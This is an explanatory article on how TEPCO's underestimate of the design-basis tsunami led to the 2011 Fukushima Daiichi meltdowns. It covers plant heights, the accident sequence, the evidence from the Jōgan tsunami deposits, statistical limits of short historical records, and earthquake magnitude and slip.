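# Fukushima Daiichi and the failure of design-basis estimates for external hazards

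## What a design basis is, and how the tsunami defeated the one at Fukushima Daiichi

Three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, on the Pacific coast of Japan, in March 2011. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the emergency power system that had replaced it. Without power, the operators could not cool the reactor fuel. The fuel melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, and the government ordered everyone within 20 km of the site to leave.

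The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, an estimate it raised to 6.1 metres in 2009. The water around the reactor buildings reached 14 to 15 metres. Engineers often have to build for natural events whose largest possible size nobody knows, and Fukushima Daiichi is one of the best documented cases of what can happen when they assume a size that is far too small.

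### Fixing a size to build for

A design basis is the set of events, with stated sizes, that a plant must withstand using its permanent safety equipment. Regulators fix one because no plant can withstand every conceivable event, and because nobody can check a claim that a plant is "safe against floods" until the size of the flood is specified. The design basis gives the designer a definite load to calculate for and the regulator something definite to inspect before granting a licence. Engineers call any event larger than those in the set, or different from them, a beyond-design-basis event.

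Some of the events in the set begin inside the plant, such as a broken pipe. Others are external hazards, which start outside the plant's own systems, such as an earthquake, a flood or a tsunami. The size stated for an external hazard must be a bounding envelope, a limit at least as severe as anything that will occur, so that a plant that meets it is also safe in every lesser case. If the limit is too low, the plant can be unsafe even if its engineering is faultless. For this reason, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety standards in force at the time of the accident called for margins large enough to cover the high uncertainty in estimates of external events, and for periodic reassessment as knowledge grew.

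In a deterministic analysis, experts set the size of the stated event by choosing one that is severe but credible, and engineers show that the plant survives it. Nobody calculates how likely the event is. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) describes how this is done for tsunamis. Analysts take a single realistic worst-case earthquake and vary details such as its position and the angle at which the fault slips.

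A probabilistic hazard analysis considers many possible earthquakes, from moderate to very large, at different distances from the site. Analysts estimate how often each one happens and how high it would raise the water at the site, then add up the frequencies of all the earthquakes that would raise it above a given level. The sum is the exceedance frequency of that level, for instance once in 10,000 years. The regulator still has to decide what frequency is low enough, but that decision is now explicit.

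When experts choose a design-basis size deterministically, it still has an exceedance frequency, even if nobody calculates it. The technical volume on safety in the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* cites 1990s studies that calculated this frequency for older earthquake design bases, which regulators in many countries had accepted without asking for one. The average interval between earthquakes of the chosen size ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 years, with a median of 10,000. Over 40 years of operation, the chance of a larger earthquake would therefore range from 4 per cent down to 0.04 per cent. TEPCO's tsunami figure was also deterministic.

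### Why a reactor that has shut down still needs cooling

A nuclear plant has three basic safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the fuel, and confining radioactive material. Control rods slide into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds.

Removing heat takes far longer. The radioactive products of the reaction keep decaying inside the fuel and give off heat, called decay heat, that cannot be turned off. If nothing carries it away, the water around the fuel boils off and the exposed fuel overheats and melts. Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out that plants draw on a nearby body of water for months even after a routine shutdown. Unit 5 at Fukushima Daiichi was out of service for inspection when the earthquake came, yet about ten hours after it lost power, its decay heat had raised the pressure enough to force open a safety valve.

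Most of the pumps and valves that do this work need electricity. The grid normally supplies alternating current (AC). If it fails, emergency diesel generators on the site take over, and batteries supply direct current (DC) to instruments, controls and some valves. A station blackout is the loss of all AC power, from both the grid and the emergency generators. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi had allowed for a blackout of eight hours, which was how long the batteries could last.

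They had also provided spare generators. Each of the six units had two emergency generators and Unit 6 had a third, which made 13. If each generator fails to start one time in a hundred and the failures are independent, two fail together one time in 10,000, and three one time in a million. Redundancy works very well against worn parts and faulty switches. An external hazard breaks the assumption of independence by causing what engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, a flood that fills a basement stops every machine in it, so adding more generators to the same basement provides no protection against the flood.

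### The heights at the plant

Engineers at Fukushima Daiichi measure heights from a reference sea level called O.P. (Onahama Peil), which lies 0.74 m below the mean sea level of Tokyo Bay. The natural ground at the site stood 30 to 35 m above O.P. TEPCO dug away more than 20 m of it and set the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 on ground at 10 m and those of Units 5 and 6 at 13 m. The lower ground gave the buildings a firm foundation, brought them closer to the loading wharf, and reduced the cost of pumping up cooling water. The IAEA judged that TEPCO probably chose the lower ground mainly for this reduction in pumping costs, assuming from recent historical records that the sea posed no danger at that height.

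| Height above O.P. | What was there |
|---|---|
| about 35 m | Emergency response centre, on the original cliff |
| 14 to 15 m | Water level around the main buildings on 11 March 2011 |
| 13 m | Ground at Units 5 and 6 |
| 10 m | Ground at Units 1 to 4 |
| 5.7 m (6.1 m from 2009) | TEPCO's estimate of the highest tsunami |
| 5.5 m | Top of the breakwater |
| 4 m | Seawater pumps on the shore |
| about 2 m | Most emergency generators of Units 1 to 5, in basements |

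Engineers call a site "dry" if everything important to safety stands above the design basis flood. That flood level was about 3 m in the plant's original permits, so even the pumps on the shore were above it. When the level was revised to 5.7 m, the pumps were no longer high enough, and TEPCO raised them. The generators were lower still, but they were in the basements of buildings, which would stay dry as long as the water didn't reach the ground around them.

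This layout created two cliff edges, points at which a small increase in a hazard causes a sudden large loss of safety. Water high enough to flood the shore pumps would cut off the seawater that cooled ten of the 13 generators, though the other three were air-cooled and could run without it. Water above 10 m would surround Units 1 to 4 and start to run into the basements, which held much of the remaining electrical equipment. A 9 m tsunami would have been a serious emergency, but one a few metres higher could disable nearly everything the operators would need to respond.

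### The accident

The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running at full power, and the other three were out of service for maintenance or inspection. Unit 1 was set to shut down automatically at a horizontal acceleration of 135 gal (135 cm/s²), and the IAEA's *Unit 1 Sequence of Events* puts the shutdown in the same minute as the earthquake. The control rods went in at all three operating reactors.

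The shaking brought down a transmission tower and badly damaged a substation, and the site lost all its grid power. The emergency generators started within about a minute, according to *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), a study by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body. For the next three quarters of an hour, cooling worked as designed.

The shaking had also exceeded its design basis. Instruments at the base of the Unit 2 reactor building recorded 550 gal in the east–west direction, against a design value of 438. The American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan* treats an excess of about 25 per cent as too small to disable safety systems, and notes that these systems were working until the tsunami came. Workers had not finished inspecting the plant before the tsunami arrived, so the evidence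 is incomplete. Still, the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had affected the main safety features, and credited Japanese engineers' conservative design for earthquakes. The engineers had not left a comparable margin for flooding.

The first tsunami wave, 4 to 5 m high, arrived at about 15:27, and the breakwater held it back. The second came roughly ten minutes later and went over the top. TEPCO's surveyors afterwards read the water level from marks on the walls: TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* gives an inundation height, meaning the level of the water at a flooded point, of 14 to 15 m above O.P. across most of the main building area. Around Units 1 to 4 the water was therefore 4 to 5 m deep. (Some accounts give 13 m, which is an estimate of the height of the wave itself.)

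The tsunami swamped the shore pumps, then entered the buildings through doorways, equipment hatches, generator air intakes, and openings for cables and pipes. Within five minutes, Units 1 to 5 were in station blackout.

Twelve of the 13 generators were now out of action. The air-cooled generators of Units 2 and 4, on the ground floor of a separate building, appear to have been undamaged, but the switchgear they needed to supply power was in the flooded basement. Only one air-cooled generator at Unit 6, in its own building on higher ground, kept running. Workers connected it to Unit 5 overnight, and the fuel in both reactors survived.

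In Units 1, 2 and 4, the flood also reached the batteries or the panels and cables that served them, and DC power failed over 10 to 15 minutes. Operators in the control room of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the pressure or water level in either reactor. They had no written procedure for losing AC and DC power together, because the plant's emergency manuals relied on working instruments. Staff resorted to wiring in batteries from vehicles.

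How long each core lasted depended on what the unit had left.

- **Unit 1** relied on an isolation condenser, which turns the reactor's steam back into water in a cold tank and returns it by gravity. The operators had stopped it just before the wave arrived, correctly, because it was cooling the reactor too fast. When the control power failed, valves inside the containment closed automatically and the operators could not restart the system. Synolakis and Kânoğlu put the start of core damage four to seven hours after the loss of power.
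- **Unit 3** kept its batteries at first. Two cooling systems driven by the reactor's own steam ran in turn until the early morning of 13 March. The operators then shut off the second, fearing that its turbine would break, and found that they could not lower the reactor's pressure enough for a fire pump to push water in. Core damage began 36 to 50 hours after the loss of power.
- **Unit 2** also had a steam-driven pump, which went on working for almost three days with nobody able to control it from the control room. Damage to the core began after 75 to 85 hours.

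At high temperatures, the metal tubes that hold the fuel react with steam and produce hydrogen. The gas leaked into the reactor buildings. Unit 1 exploded at 15:36 on 12 March, minutes after workers connected a temporary power cable and a line for pumping in seawater, and the blast damaged both. The explosion at Unit 3 on the morning of 14 March wrecked nearby hoses and fire engines and disabled the pressure vent that workers had prepared for Unit 2. Early on 15 March, an explosion tore open the Unit 4 building. Unit 4's reactor held no fuel, but the unit shared a vent stack with Unit 3. The designers had expected a blackout to last at most eight hours, but grid power did not return to Units 1 and 2 until 20 March, after nine days.

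### What a few metres decided

Nuclear engineers rely on defence in depth, the principle that several independent layers of protection stand between a fault and a release of radioactivity. At Fukushima Daiichi the layers were not independent in a flood. The IAEA found that the flood hit the first three layers (normal operation, correcting abnormal events and controlling accidents) at once. The flood also left the staff without the means to use the fourth, which is meant to keep a severe accident from getting worse.

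Neighbouring plants fared differently in the same tsunami. Onagawa, to the north, was closer to the epicentre and faced a wave of about 13 m, but its main buildings stood on ground at 14.8 m, which stayed above the sea even after the earthquake had lowered the coast there by a metre. Seawater still came through a pump conduit into the basement of one reactor building and flooded cooling pumps, which disabled two emergency generators. The remaining generators kept supplying power, and all three reactors were in cold shutdown by the next morning. Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other plant 12 km to the south, had ground at 12 m and lost nine of its 12 generators to flooding. One grid line survived, so its operators could still monitor their reactors, and they had all four safe within four days. The National Research Council warns that the outcome at Daini could have been far worse without that line.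 Ground level therefore mattered, but it was not the only reason these plants avoided Daiichi's fate.

### Who was responsible for the figure

TEPCO, the operator, calculated the design tsunami height and decided what protection to build. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator until the independent Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced it in 2012, could have pressed TEPCO to do more. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion (HERP), a government body, publishes long-term forecasts of earthquakes around Japan. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), a professional association, issued the 2002 method that power companies used to calculate design tsunamis. Before the accident, no Japanese rule required a full reassessment of a site's hazards during a plant's life, so a new HERP forecast did not by itself oblige TEPCO or NISA to act.

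An estimate like 5.7 m is the result of several steps, and an error in an early step affects the result. Analysts have to gather the record of past tsunamis, choose the largest earthquake to assume, and compute the wave it would send to the plant. They should also estimate how often such a wave will come. When a higher estimate turns up, the operator and the regulator must decide whether to act on it or wait for more research, and people outside both organizations need some way to check the result. Because the estimate may still be wrong, the plant also needs protection that works when the water comes higher than anyone predicted. US plants now keep portable pumps and generators for this purpose, under strategies called FLEX.

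## Gathering the record of past tsunamis

An estimate of the largest tsunami that could reach a site starts with past tsunamis there. Tide gauges give exact heights, but on Japan's north-eastern coast their records cover little more than a century. Written accounts go back more than a thousand years, but they have long gaps and few measurements. The sand layers that tsunamis leave on low ground go back even further, and geologists can use them to work out roughly when the water came and how far inland it got. TEPCO's engineers based their first estimate on a single tide reading.

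### A reading from Onahama and a platform at 10 m

When the government approved the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi in 1966, Japan had no clear guideline on tsunamis for nuclear plants, and designers worked from the marks left by known tsunamis. According to the 2012 report of TEPCO's own inquiry, the engineers used the highest level that the 1960 Chilean tsunami had reached at Onahama Port, south of the site, which was 3.122 m above O.P. The magnitude 9.5 earthquake that caused the tsunami is the largest ever recorded by instruments. The tsunami took 23 hours to cross the Pacific and killed 138 people in Japan.

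This was normal practice. The National Research Council notes that designers of tsunami walls along Japan's east coast relied on the same Chilean tsunami, and the owner of the Tokai Daini plant, further south, took its highest water level from a 1958 typhoon. Officials accepted the Chilean figure under a 1970 government guideline that told plant owners to allow for the greatest natural forces they could predict from past records.

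The engineers also had an argument for expecting nothing higher than the Chilean tsunami. A former employee who worked on the plant's construction told TEPCO's inquiry that they had expected nearby earthquakes to cause the highest waves until the Chilean tsunami exceeded them. They knew that nearby earthquakes had sent enormous waves into the Sanriku coast, to the north, but they attributed the waves' height to the coast's narrow inlets, which funnel the water. The Fukushima coast is straight, and they believed that earthquakes south of Sendai were small. Their belief about earthquakes was the weak part of the argument because good records covered only a short period.

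Both the National Research Council and Synolakis and Kânoğlu object to the three decimal places. Millimetre precision is meaningless in an estimate of this kind, and the figure came from a harbour well down the coast. Tsunami heights can vary greatly over such distances. In 2011 the wave was about 13 m high at Fukushima Daiichi and about 9 m at Fukushima Daini, 12 km away. The engineers took an accurate measurement of one tsunami at one port and used it as a limit on all tsunamis at another site.

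The highest known water level, 3.122 m, helped to set the height of the ground. TEPCO's inquiry summarised the engineers' reasoning from a 1971 engineering journal. They judged 4 m to be high enough for the seawater pumps. For the reactor buildings, they started from the bedrock. The upper part of the 30 m bluff was sandstone that crumbled easily, and the first layer firm enough to carry a reactor was mudstone at 4 m below O.P. With the foundations at that depth, ground at 10 m suited the entrances of the Unit 1 reactor building. The engineers also calculated that the total cost of cutting down the bluff, digging the foundation pits and building the access road would be lowest with the ground at about 10 m. Lower ground also saved on pumping.

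The bedrock explains the depth of the foundations but not the level of the ground around them, since builders can dig a deeper pit from higher ground at greater expense. Ten metres was the cheapest level. It was also more than three times the height of the Chilean tsunami, so the tsunami estimate did not affect the decision. A better estimate would have changed the layout only if it had come close to 10 m, and nobody at the time was looking for one that high.

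### The same question at Onagawa

The Tohoku Electric Power Company faced the same choice at Onagawa and began with almost the same estimate. In 1968, according to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, a committee of its civil engineers interviewed local people and concluded from the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 that the highest tsunami at the site was likely to be about 3 m. The committee then considered two older tsunamis, of 869 and 1611. Although its members didn't know how high either had been at Onagawa, they set the ground at 14.8 m, nearly five times their estimate.

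Before it applied in 1987 to build a second reactor, the company also searched the Sendai plain for traces of the 869 tsunami and simulated the 1611 tsunami. The simulation gave a height of 9.1 m at the plant. A 2002 study raised the estimate to 13.6 m, which was still lower than the ground at the plant.

TEPCO's inquiry used Onagawa to argue that the ground at Fukushima Daiichi had not been unreasonably low. It compared the height of each site with the latest design tsunami and expressed the gap as a share of the site's height. The gap was 39 per cent at Fukushima Daiichi (10 m against 6.1 m), 34 per cent at Tokai Daini and only 8 per cent at Onagawa. The arithmetic is right, but by 2011 Onagawa's estimate was realistic and Fukushima Daiichi's was far too low, so the wider margin at Fukushima Daiichi gave little protection.

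Tohoku Electric did have more reason to worry than TEPCO. Onagawa is closer to the Sanriku coast, where the 1896 tsunami had reached 38 m and killed 22,000 people. Tohoku Electric was also lucky, because the site had subsided by the time the 2011 tsunami arrived and stood less than a metre above the top of the wave. Even so, the committee's reasoning was sound, unlike TEPCO's. Its members knew that large tsunamis had struck the region but not how large they had been, and they took that uncertainty as a reason to build higher.

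### What the written record contained

The older of the two tsunamis that concerned the Onagawa committee struck on a summer day in 869. Historians name it after the Jōgan era of the Japanese calendar. *Numerical simulation of the AD 869 Jogan tsunami* (Satake, Namegaya and Yamaki, 2008) quotes at length the account in the *Nihon Sandai Jitsuroku*, an official court history. According to this history, the ground shook so hard that people could not stand. The sea roared like thunder, and water ran inland as far as a castle town, covering the fields and roads. About a thousand people drowned because they had no time to take to boats or climb the hills. Most scholars identify the castle as Tagajō, north of Sendai, though some place it at Iwanuma, south of the city.

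The passage gives no wave height, and the flooded area it describes is well north of Fukushima Daiichi, but it does establish that the Jōgan tsunami was unusual. Satake and colleagues point out that the 1896 and 1933 tsunamis, though destructive on the Sanriku coast, rose no more than a few metres on the Sendai plain. A wave that drowned a thousand people there must have been much larger or started somewhere else.

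After the accident, some commentators argued that nobody had documented the Jōgan tsunami until 2001, long after TEPCO built the plant. Synolakis and Kânoğlu reject this. In 1974 the tsunami researchers Soloviev and Go published a catalogue of tsunamis in the western Pacific, in which they listed 19 studies of the 869 event from the period 1868 to 1969. They estimated the earthquake at magnitude 8.6 and gave the tsunami an intensity of 4, among their highest values for Japan. The intensity *I* depends on the average height *H* of the water along the coast, in metres:

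*I* = log₂(√2 × *H*)

An intensity of 4 therefore corresponds to an average of about 11 m. The 1611 tsunami also received a 4, the 1896 tsunami a 3.75 and the 1933 tsunami a 3.5. Synolakis and Kânoğlu warn against taking such averages literally, because for old events they are based on a few reports by chroniclers who may never have seen the places concerned. The values are useful for ranking events within one catalogue, and from 1974 on, anyone who consulted this one could see that the two tsunamis without measured heights were among the worst known on that coast.

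Old entries can also be wrong. Soloviev and Go gave an earthquake of November 1677, off the Bōsō peninsula near Tokyo, a magnitude of 7.4, but seismologists now put it at 8.4. They estimate that its tsunami was 3.5 to 7 m high on the southern Fukushima coast, which is higher than the Chilean reading. The earthquake happened within the period for which Japan has fairly good documents.

In October 1993, after a tsunami had devastated the island of Okushiri, the government told power companies to check their plants again. TEPCO searched the literature on older tsunamis and reported in March 1994 that the 1611 tsunami would have been lower at Fukushima Daiichi than the Chilean one. From a 1990 paper about wave heights on the Sendai plain, it concluded that the Jōgan tsunami of 869 had probably been no larger than that of 1611. The new figure for the plant was 3.5 m, and TEPCO decided that it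 did not need to act.

This reasoning is incomplete because the height of a tsunami at a given place depends on where the fault slipped as well as on how much. Two tsunamis of equal height at Sendai can therefore have very different heights 90 km to the south. To dismiss the Jōgan tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO needed to know how far south the tsunami's source had extended, which nobody knew in 1994.

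Reports differ on how far back TEPCO looked. The National's *Designers of Japan's stricken nuclear power plant ignored risk evidence*, published two weeks after the earthquake, states that the company's engineers left out every earthquake before 1896. TEPCO's inquiry, however, lists calculations made in 1994 and 2002 for the 1611 tsunami. The newspaper may have been describing a different study, since it also discusses a reassessment that TEPCO had presented four months earlier. By either account, the Jōgan tsunami did not affect the design.

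*Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) cites a list of twelve tsunamis in and around Japan since 1498 that rose above 10 m somewhere, or about one every 40 years. Six of them rose above 20 m. This is not the rate for any single site, because the highest reading often comes from one steep inlet, but 3.122 m still looks like a strange upper limit for a plant that would operate for decades. Acton and Hibbs concede that warnings like these are far easier to pick out after a disaster than before it, when they are scattered through a large literature.

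### How geologists read a layer of sand

A tsunami picks up sand as it crosses a beach and drops it inland as the flow slows. If the sand falls on a marsh, plants grow over it and new peat buries it. Centuries later, a geologist can push a tube into the ground and bring up a core of dark peat crossed by a pale band of sand, often only a few centimetres thick.

River floods and storms also deposit sand, so the geologist has to rule them out. The sand came from the sea if it contains diatoms (microscopic algae with glassy shells) that live in salt or brackish water, and the mud above and below it contains freshwater species. A tsunami layer also becomes thinner and finer-grained inland and can continue for kilometres. Storm surges on this coast mostly erode the beach rather than spread sand across the plain.

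Geologists usually bracket the year of a tsunami by dating the peat directly below and above the sand layer, according to AIST, the national research institute whose geologists did much of this work. The plains of Sendai and Ishinomaki have a better marker, a layer of ash from a volcanic eruption in 915, and the sand from 869 lies just beneath it. Satake and colleagues graded each find by how well it fitted this pattern, giving a lower grade to layers that had no ash above them or whose dates were out of order.

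It is hard to measure how far a past tsunami ran inland because the coast has moved. In 869 the shoreline was about 1 km inland of its present position at Sendai and 1 to 1.5 km inland at Ishinomaki. Measured from that older shoreline, the tsunami sand extends 1 to 3 km inland across most of the Sendai plain and more than 3 km at Ishinomaki. In *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan earthquake*, Shishikura, Sawai and Namegaya (2011) concluded from nearly 400 cores taken on the two plains that the water had run 3 to 4 km inland.

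Researchers infer the earthquake from the sand by trial and error. They reconstruct the landscape of the time, assume a fault, calculate how its slip would raise and lower the seabed, and simulate the wave until it floods the land. Then they compare the flooded area with where the sand lies and try another fault. Sugawara, Imamura and colleagues (2011), in *Reconstruction of the AD 869 Jogan earthquake induced tsunami*, did this for three possible fault positions and checked how much the result depended on the tide at the time. The description of an assumed fault and its slip is called a source model, and every calculation of wave height at a plant needs one.

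Satake and colleagues tested ten source models against the farthest sand along eight lines running inland. They divided the simulated flooding distance by the distance to the farthest sand, so a value of 1 means that the simulated water just reached that sand.

| Assumed source | Length × width (km) | Slip (m) | Flooding distance ÷ sand distance (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault beyond the trench, as in 1933 | 200 × 50 | 5 | 0.01 |
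| Local fault in Sendai Bay | 40 × 20 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Shallow slip near the trench, as in 1896 | 200 × 50 | 5 | 0.24 |
| Plate boundary, narrow (two depths) | 200 × 50 | 5 | 0.51 to 0.58 |
| Plate boundary, narrow and longer | 300 × 50 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Plate boundary, wide (two depths) | 200 × 100 | 5 | 0.77 to 0.78 |
| Plate boundary, wide, more slip | 200 × 100 | 7 | 0.99 |
| Plate boundary, short, most slip | 100 × 100 | 10 | 0.99 |

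An earthquake like those of 1896 and 1933, which had shaped tsunami planning on this coast, would have left most of the sand sites dry. Flooding them required the boundary between the two tectonic plates to slip by at least 7 m across a width of 100 km, in an earthquake of about magnitude 8.4.

The length of the fault remains uncertain, though. The last two models in the table fit equally well, although one fault is twice as long as the other. Satake and colleagues kept the length at 200 km in most of their runs and wrote that determining it would require surveys to the north, in Iwate, or to the south, in Fukushima and Ibaraki. Length was the dimension that mattered most for TEPCO, because lengthening a fault to 300 km in the simulations spread the high water beyond Sendai Bay to the Fukushima coast. In *Numerical simulation of the AD 869 Jogan tsunami* (2010), Namegaya, Satake and Yamaki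 extended the comparison to a lowland at the mouth of the Ukedo river, in Fukushima Prefecture. By then, TEPCO's engineers had run their own simulations with the 2008 source models and obtained waves well above their design figure.

The cores also showed that similar tsunamis had struck before 869. Older sheets of sand lie beneath the Jōgan layer, and geologists working on the Sendai plain had traced three large tsunamis in about 3,000 years. The National Research Council cites an estimate, published in 2001, of 800 to 1,100 years between them. Satake and colleagues give 600 to 1,300 years. By 2011, 1,142 years had passed since the Jōgan tsunami.

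Even a planner who accepted all of this would have expected a smaller event than the one in 2011. Sugawara (2011) compared the Jōgan fault, at least 200 km long, with the 2011 rupture, about 500 km long. But the Jōgan figures are minimums because, as Satake and colleagues noted in 2008, the water certainly reached the innermost sand and may have gone further. Namegaya and Satake (2014) checked this against the 2011 tsunami. They found that it had flooded land well beyond its own sand, and that the water at the innermost sand sites on the same two plains had been about 1 m deep and still moving at 0.6 m per second. A source model in which the water reaches only as far as the sand therefore underestimates the earthquake. Later simulations of both sand and water movement put the 869 earthquake in the magnitude 9 class, slightly smaller than the 2011 earthquake.

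### TEPCO's survey of the Fukushima coast

Satake and colleagues had asked for surveys in Fukushima, and TEPCO carried one out. According to TEPCO's inquiry, Masao Yoshida, who headed the department responsible, wanted more accurate information about the Jōgan tsunami. Another possible motive was to find grounds for ignoring HERP's warning that a large earthquake could strike off Fukushima. When TEPCO asked a member of HERP how it should respond, the expert said that a company ignoring the warning would need positive evidence, and suggested that a survey of deposits might supply it by showing that no such tsunami had ever happened.

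Synolakis and Kânoğlu found two conflicting accounts of the result. In one, TEPCO reported no evidence of tsunami deposits. In the other, it found deposits north of the plant, at heights of 0.5 m and 4 m, and dismissed them as unimportant. TEPCO's inquiry agrees with the second account that deposits were found. It reports Jōgan sand up to about 4 m above sea level in the north of Fukushima Prefecture and none in the south, from Tomioka to Iwaki. TEPCO told the National Research Council the same. The first account may be a garbled report of the southern half of the survey. The inquiry's account is probably the better one, because it is more specific and comes from the company that did the work. It is also less favourable to TEPCO than a finding of no deposits. Tomioka is just south of Fukushima Daiichi, so the plant is close to the edge of the area where surveyors found sand.

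TEPCO concluded that the survey did not agree with the 2008 source model and that the model needed more research. It submitted a paper on the survey in January 2011, two months before the accident. TEPCO had treated the height of the sand as the run-up, the highest ground the water reached. But sand at 4 m shows only that the water rose above 4 m, not how far above, so a simulation that puts the water several metres higher does not contradict the survey.

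The missing sand in the south was even weaker evidence. A tsunami leaves a lasting layer only where there is loose sand to carry, low ground for it to settle on, and a marsh or lake to bury it before wind, rain or farming disturbs it. Much of the coast near the plant is cliff. A Japanese seismologist quoted by Synolakis and Kânoğlu remarked that there was naturally no record of great tsunami damage at a spot where a high cliff had stood. TEPCO had removed the cliff at its site, so water that would once have broken against it could reach the buildings. Even where conditions are suitable, a layer is easy to miss. Ploughing has mixed the top 10 to 20 cm of soil in parts of the Sendai plain, and a core samples a patch of ground only a few centimetres across.

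A survey that finds no tsunami sand is stronger evidence against a past tsunami if the survey was likely to find sand had one occurred. Suppose a geologist initially puts the probability that a large tsunami once flooded a stretch of coast at 50 per cent. On a cliffed coast, where a survey might find the evidence three times in ten, an empty result lowers that probability to 0.35/0.85, or 41 per cent. On a marshy plain, where a survey would succeed nine times in ten, the same result lowers it to 9 per cent. These success rates are invented for illustration, but geologists need an estimate of this kind to interpret an empty result from a real survey. A sand layer that contains marine diatoms and has ash on top, by contrast, is close to proof that the sea reached the site.

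### How much a short record can rule out

TEPCO's staff told the National Research Council that one reason they had not acted on higher estimates was that there were no records of large earthquakes along the trench off Fukushima. The strength of that argument depends on the length of the record, and the effect of length can be calculated.

Suppose that large tsunamis strike a place at random, at an average rate of λ per year. The probability that none comes in *T* years is

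P(none) = e^(−λ*T*)

Usable written records for this coast cover roughly 400 years, back to about the time of the 1611 tsunami. If a tsunami of a given size occurs once in 1,000 years on average, then λ = 1/1,000 and λ*T* = 0.4, and the probability that the records contain no tsunami of that size is e^(−0.4), or about 67 per cent.

The same formula gives the highest rate that an empty record leaves possible. The usual standard of 95 per cent confidence excludes any rate that would produce an empty record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−λ*T*) equal to 0.05 gives λ*T* ≈ 3, so a quiet 400 years excludes only rates above 3/400 per year, or one tsunami every 133 years. Acton and Hibbs describe the international practice as protecting plants against events that may occur only once in 10,000 years. A quiet 400 years cannot exclude a rate 75 times as high.

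A third calculation tests the practice of building for the largest event on record. If every year is equally likely to bring the largest tsunami, the chance that the next *m* years will bring a higher one than any in the past *n* years is *m*/(*n* + *m*). The table below applies all three calculations to records of different lengths, assuming a plant life of 40 years.

| Length of record | Chance of missing a once-in-1,000-year tsunami | Highest rate an empty record leaves possible | Chance that the next 40 years beat the record |
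|---|---|---|---|
| 70 years (1896 to 1966) | 93% | once in 23 years | 36% |
| 400 years | 67% | once in 133 years | 9% |
| 3,000 years | 5% | once in 1,000 years | 1.3% |
| 30,000 years | practically nil | once in 10,000 years | 0.13% |

The first row is roughly the position of an engineer in the 1960s who considered only tsunamis since 1896. The third row reflects the record that geologists had from sand on the Sendai plain by 2001. The geological work mattered so much because a survey reaching back 3,000 years has a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one once-in-1,000-years tsunami, provided that each one left sand where geologists could find it.

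These figures assume that tsunamis occur at random, regardless of when the last one struck. Strain builds up on a fault between earthquakes, so the real pattern may be more regular. If it is, the danger in 2011 was above average, because the time since 869 had exceeded the longer of the two intervals that the National Research Council cites. Even at the average rate, the chance of such a tsunami on the Sendai plain within a 40-year period was about 4 per cent. The rate at Fukushima Daiichi itself could have been lower, and finding out required knowing the length of the Jōgan fault.

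As the last row shows, a company would need a 30,000-year record with no tsunami at the site to show, from that record alone, that one comes less than once in 10,000 years. No coast has a record that long, and 20,000 years ago the sea was more than 100 m lower, so the shore was somewhere else. An upper limit for events that rare must come from knowledge of what the offshore faults can do.

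## Deciding the largest earthquake to assume

The fault that threatens Fukushima Daiichi is a subduction zone, a boundary where one tectonic plate sinks beneath another. Here the Pacific plate moves west at about 8.5 cm a year and sinks beneath northern Honshu at the Japan Trench, about 200 km offshore. Friction locks parts of the two plates together, so the sinking plate drags down the edge of the upper one and bends it. When a locked part gives way, the upper plate springs back towards the ocean and lifts the seabed and the water above it. *Insights from the great 2011 Japan earthquake* (Lay and Kanamori, 2011) reports that the seabed rose by as much as 5 m over 15,000 km² in that earthquake.

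In 2002, two Japanese bodies published different conclusions about how large an earthquake could strike off Fukushima. JSCE's method for nuclear plants included no earthquake on the stretch of the Japan Trench off Fukushima. HERP, the government's forecasting body, concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench.

### Magnitude, area and slip

The size of an earthquake depends on how much of the fault breaks and how far it slips. Seismologists multiply the area *A*, the average slip *D* and the rigidity of the rock *μ* to get the seismic moment, *M*₀ = *μAD*. They then convert the moment to a magnitude. Kagan and Jackson (2011), in *Tohoku earthquake*, use this formula, with the moment in newton metres:

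*m* = ⅔ (log₁₀ *M*₀ − 9)

Each whole step in magnitude therefore multiplies the moment by about 32. The table applies the formula to four ruptures, assuming a rigidity of 30 gigapascals. The first is invented for comparison, and the last uses the average slip needed to reach magnitude 9.0.

| Rupture | Length × width (km) | Average slip (m) | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch of the plate boundary | 60 × 40 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
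| Narrow strip beside the trench | 200 × 50 | 5 | 8.1 |
| One of the source models for 869 | 200 × 100 | 7 | 8.4 |
| Main part of the 2011 rupture | 300 × 200 | 18 | 9.0 |

The slip matters most for the tsunami. In 2004 Emile Okal and Costas Synolakis found that the highest run-up on a nearby coast is typically about twice the slip on the fault. By that rule of thumb, an earthquake only slightly above magnitude 8, with 5 m of slip, can send water to a height of about 10 m somewhere on the coast.

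Some earthquakes raise much larger tsunamis than their shaking suggests. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価について* (2002), the long-term evaluation of earthquakes along the Japan Trench, defines a tsunami earthquake as one in which the fault slips more slowly than usual, so that a large tsunami can follow shaking that people hardly notice. The 1896 Sanriku earthquake is the standard example. The shaking from the November 1677 earthquake off the Bōsō peninsula suggests a magnitude of only 6 to 6.5, but the tsunami suggests about 8. Seismologists therefore also calculate a tsunami magnitude, Mt, from wave heights along the coast.

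### One segment at a time, or the whole margin

An analyst with a list of past earthquakes still has to decide where the next large one can happen. One approach is to divide the plate boundary into segments and assume that the largest earthquake known in each segment is the largest it can produce. This approach is based on the theory of characteristic earthquakes, in which a segment breaks repeatedly in events of similar size. The alternative is to take the largest earthquake known anywhere on the boundary and assume that it can strike at the point closest to the site.

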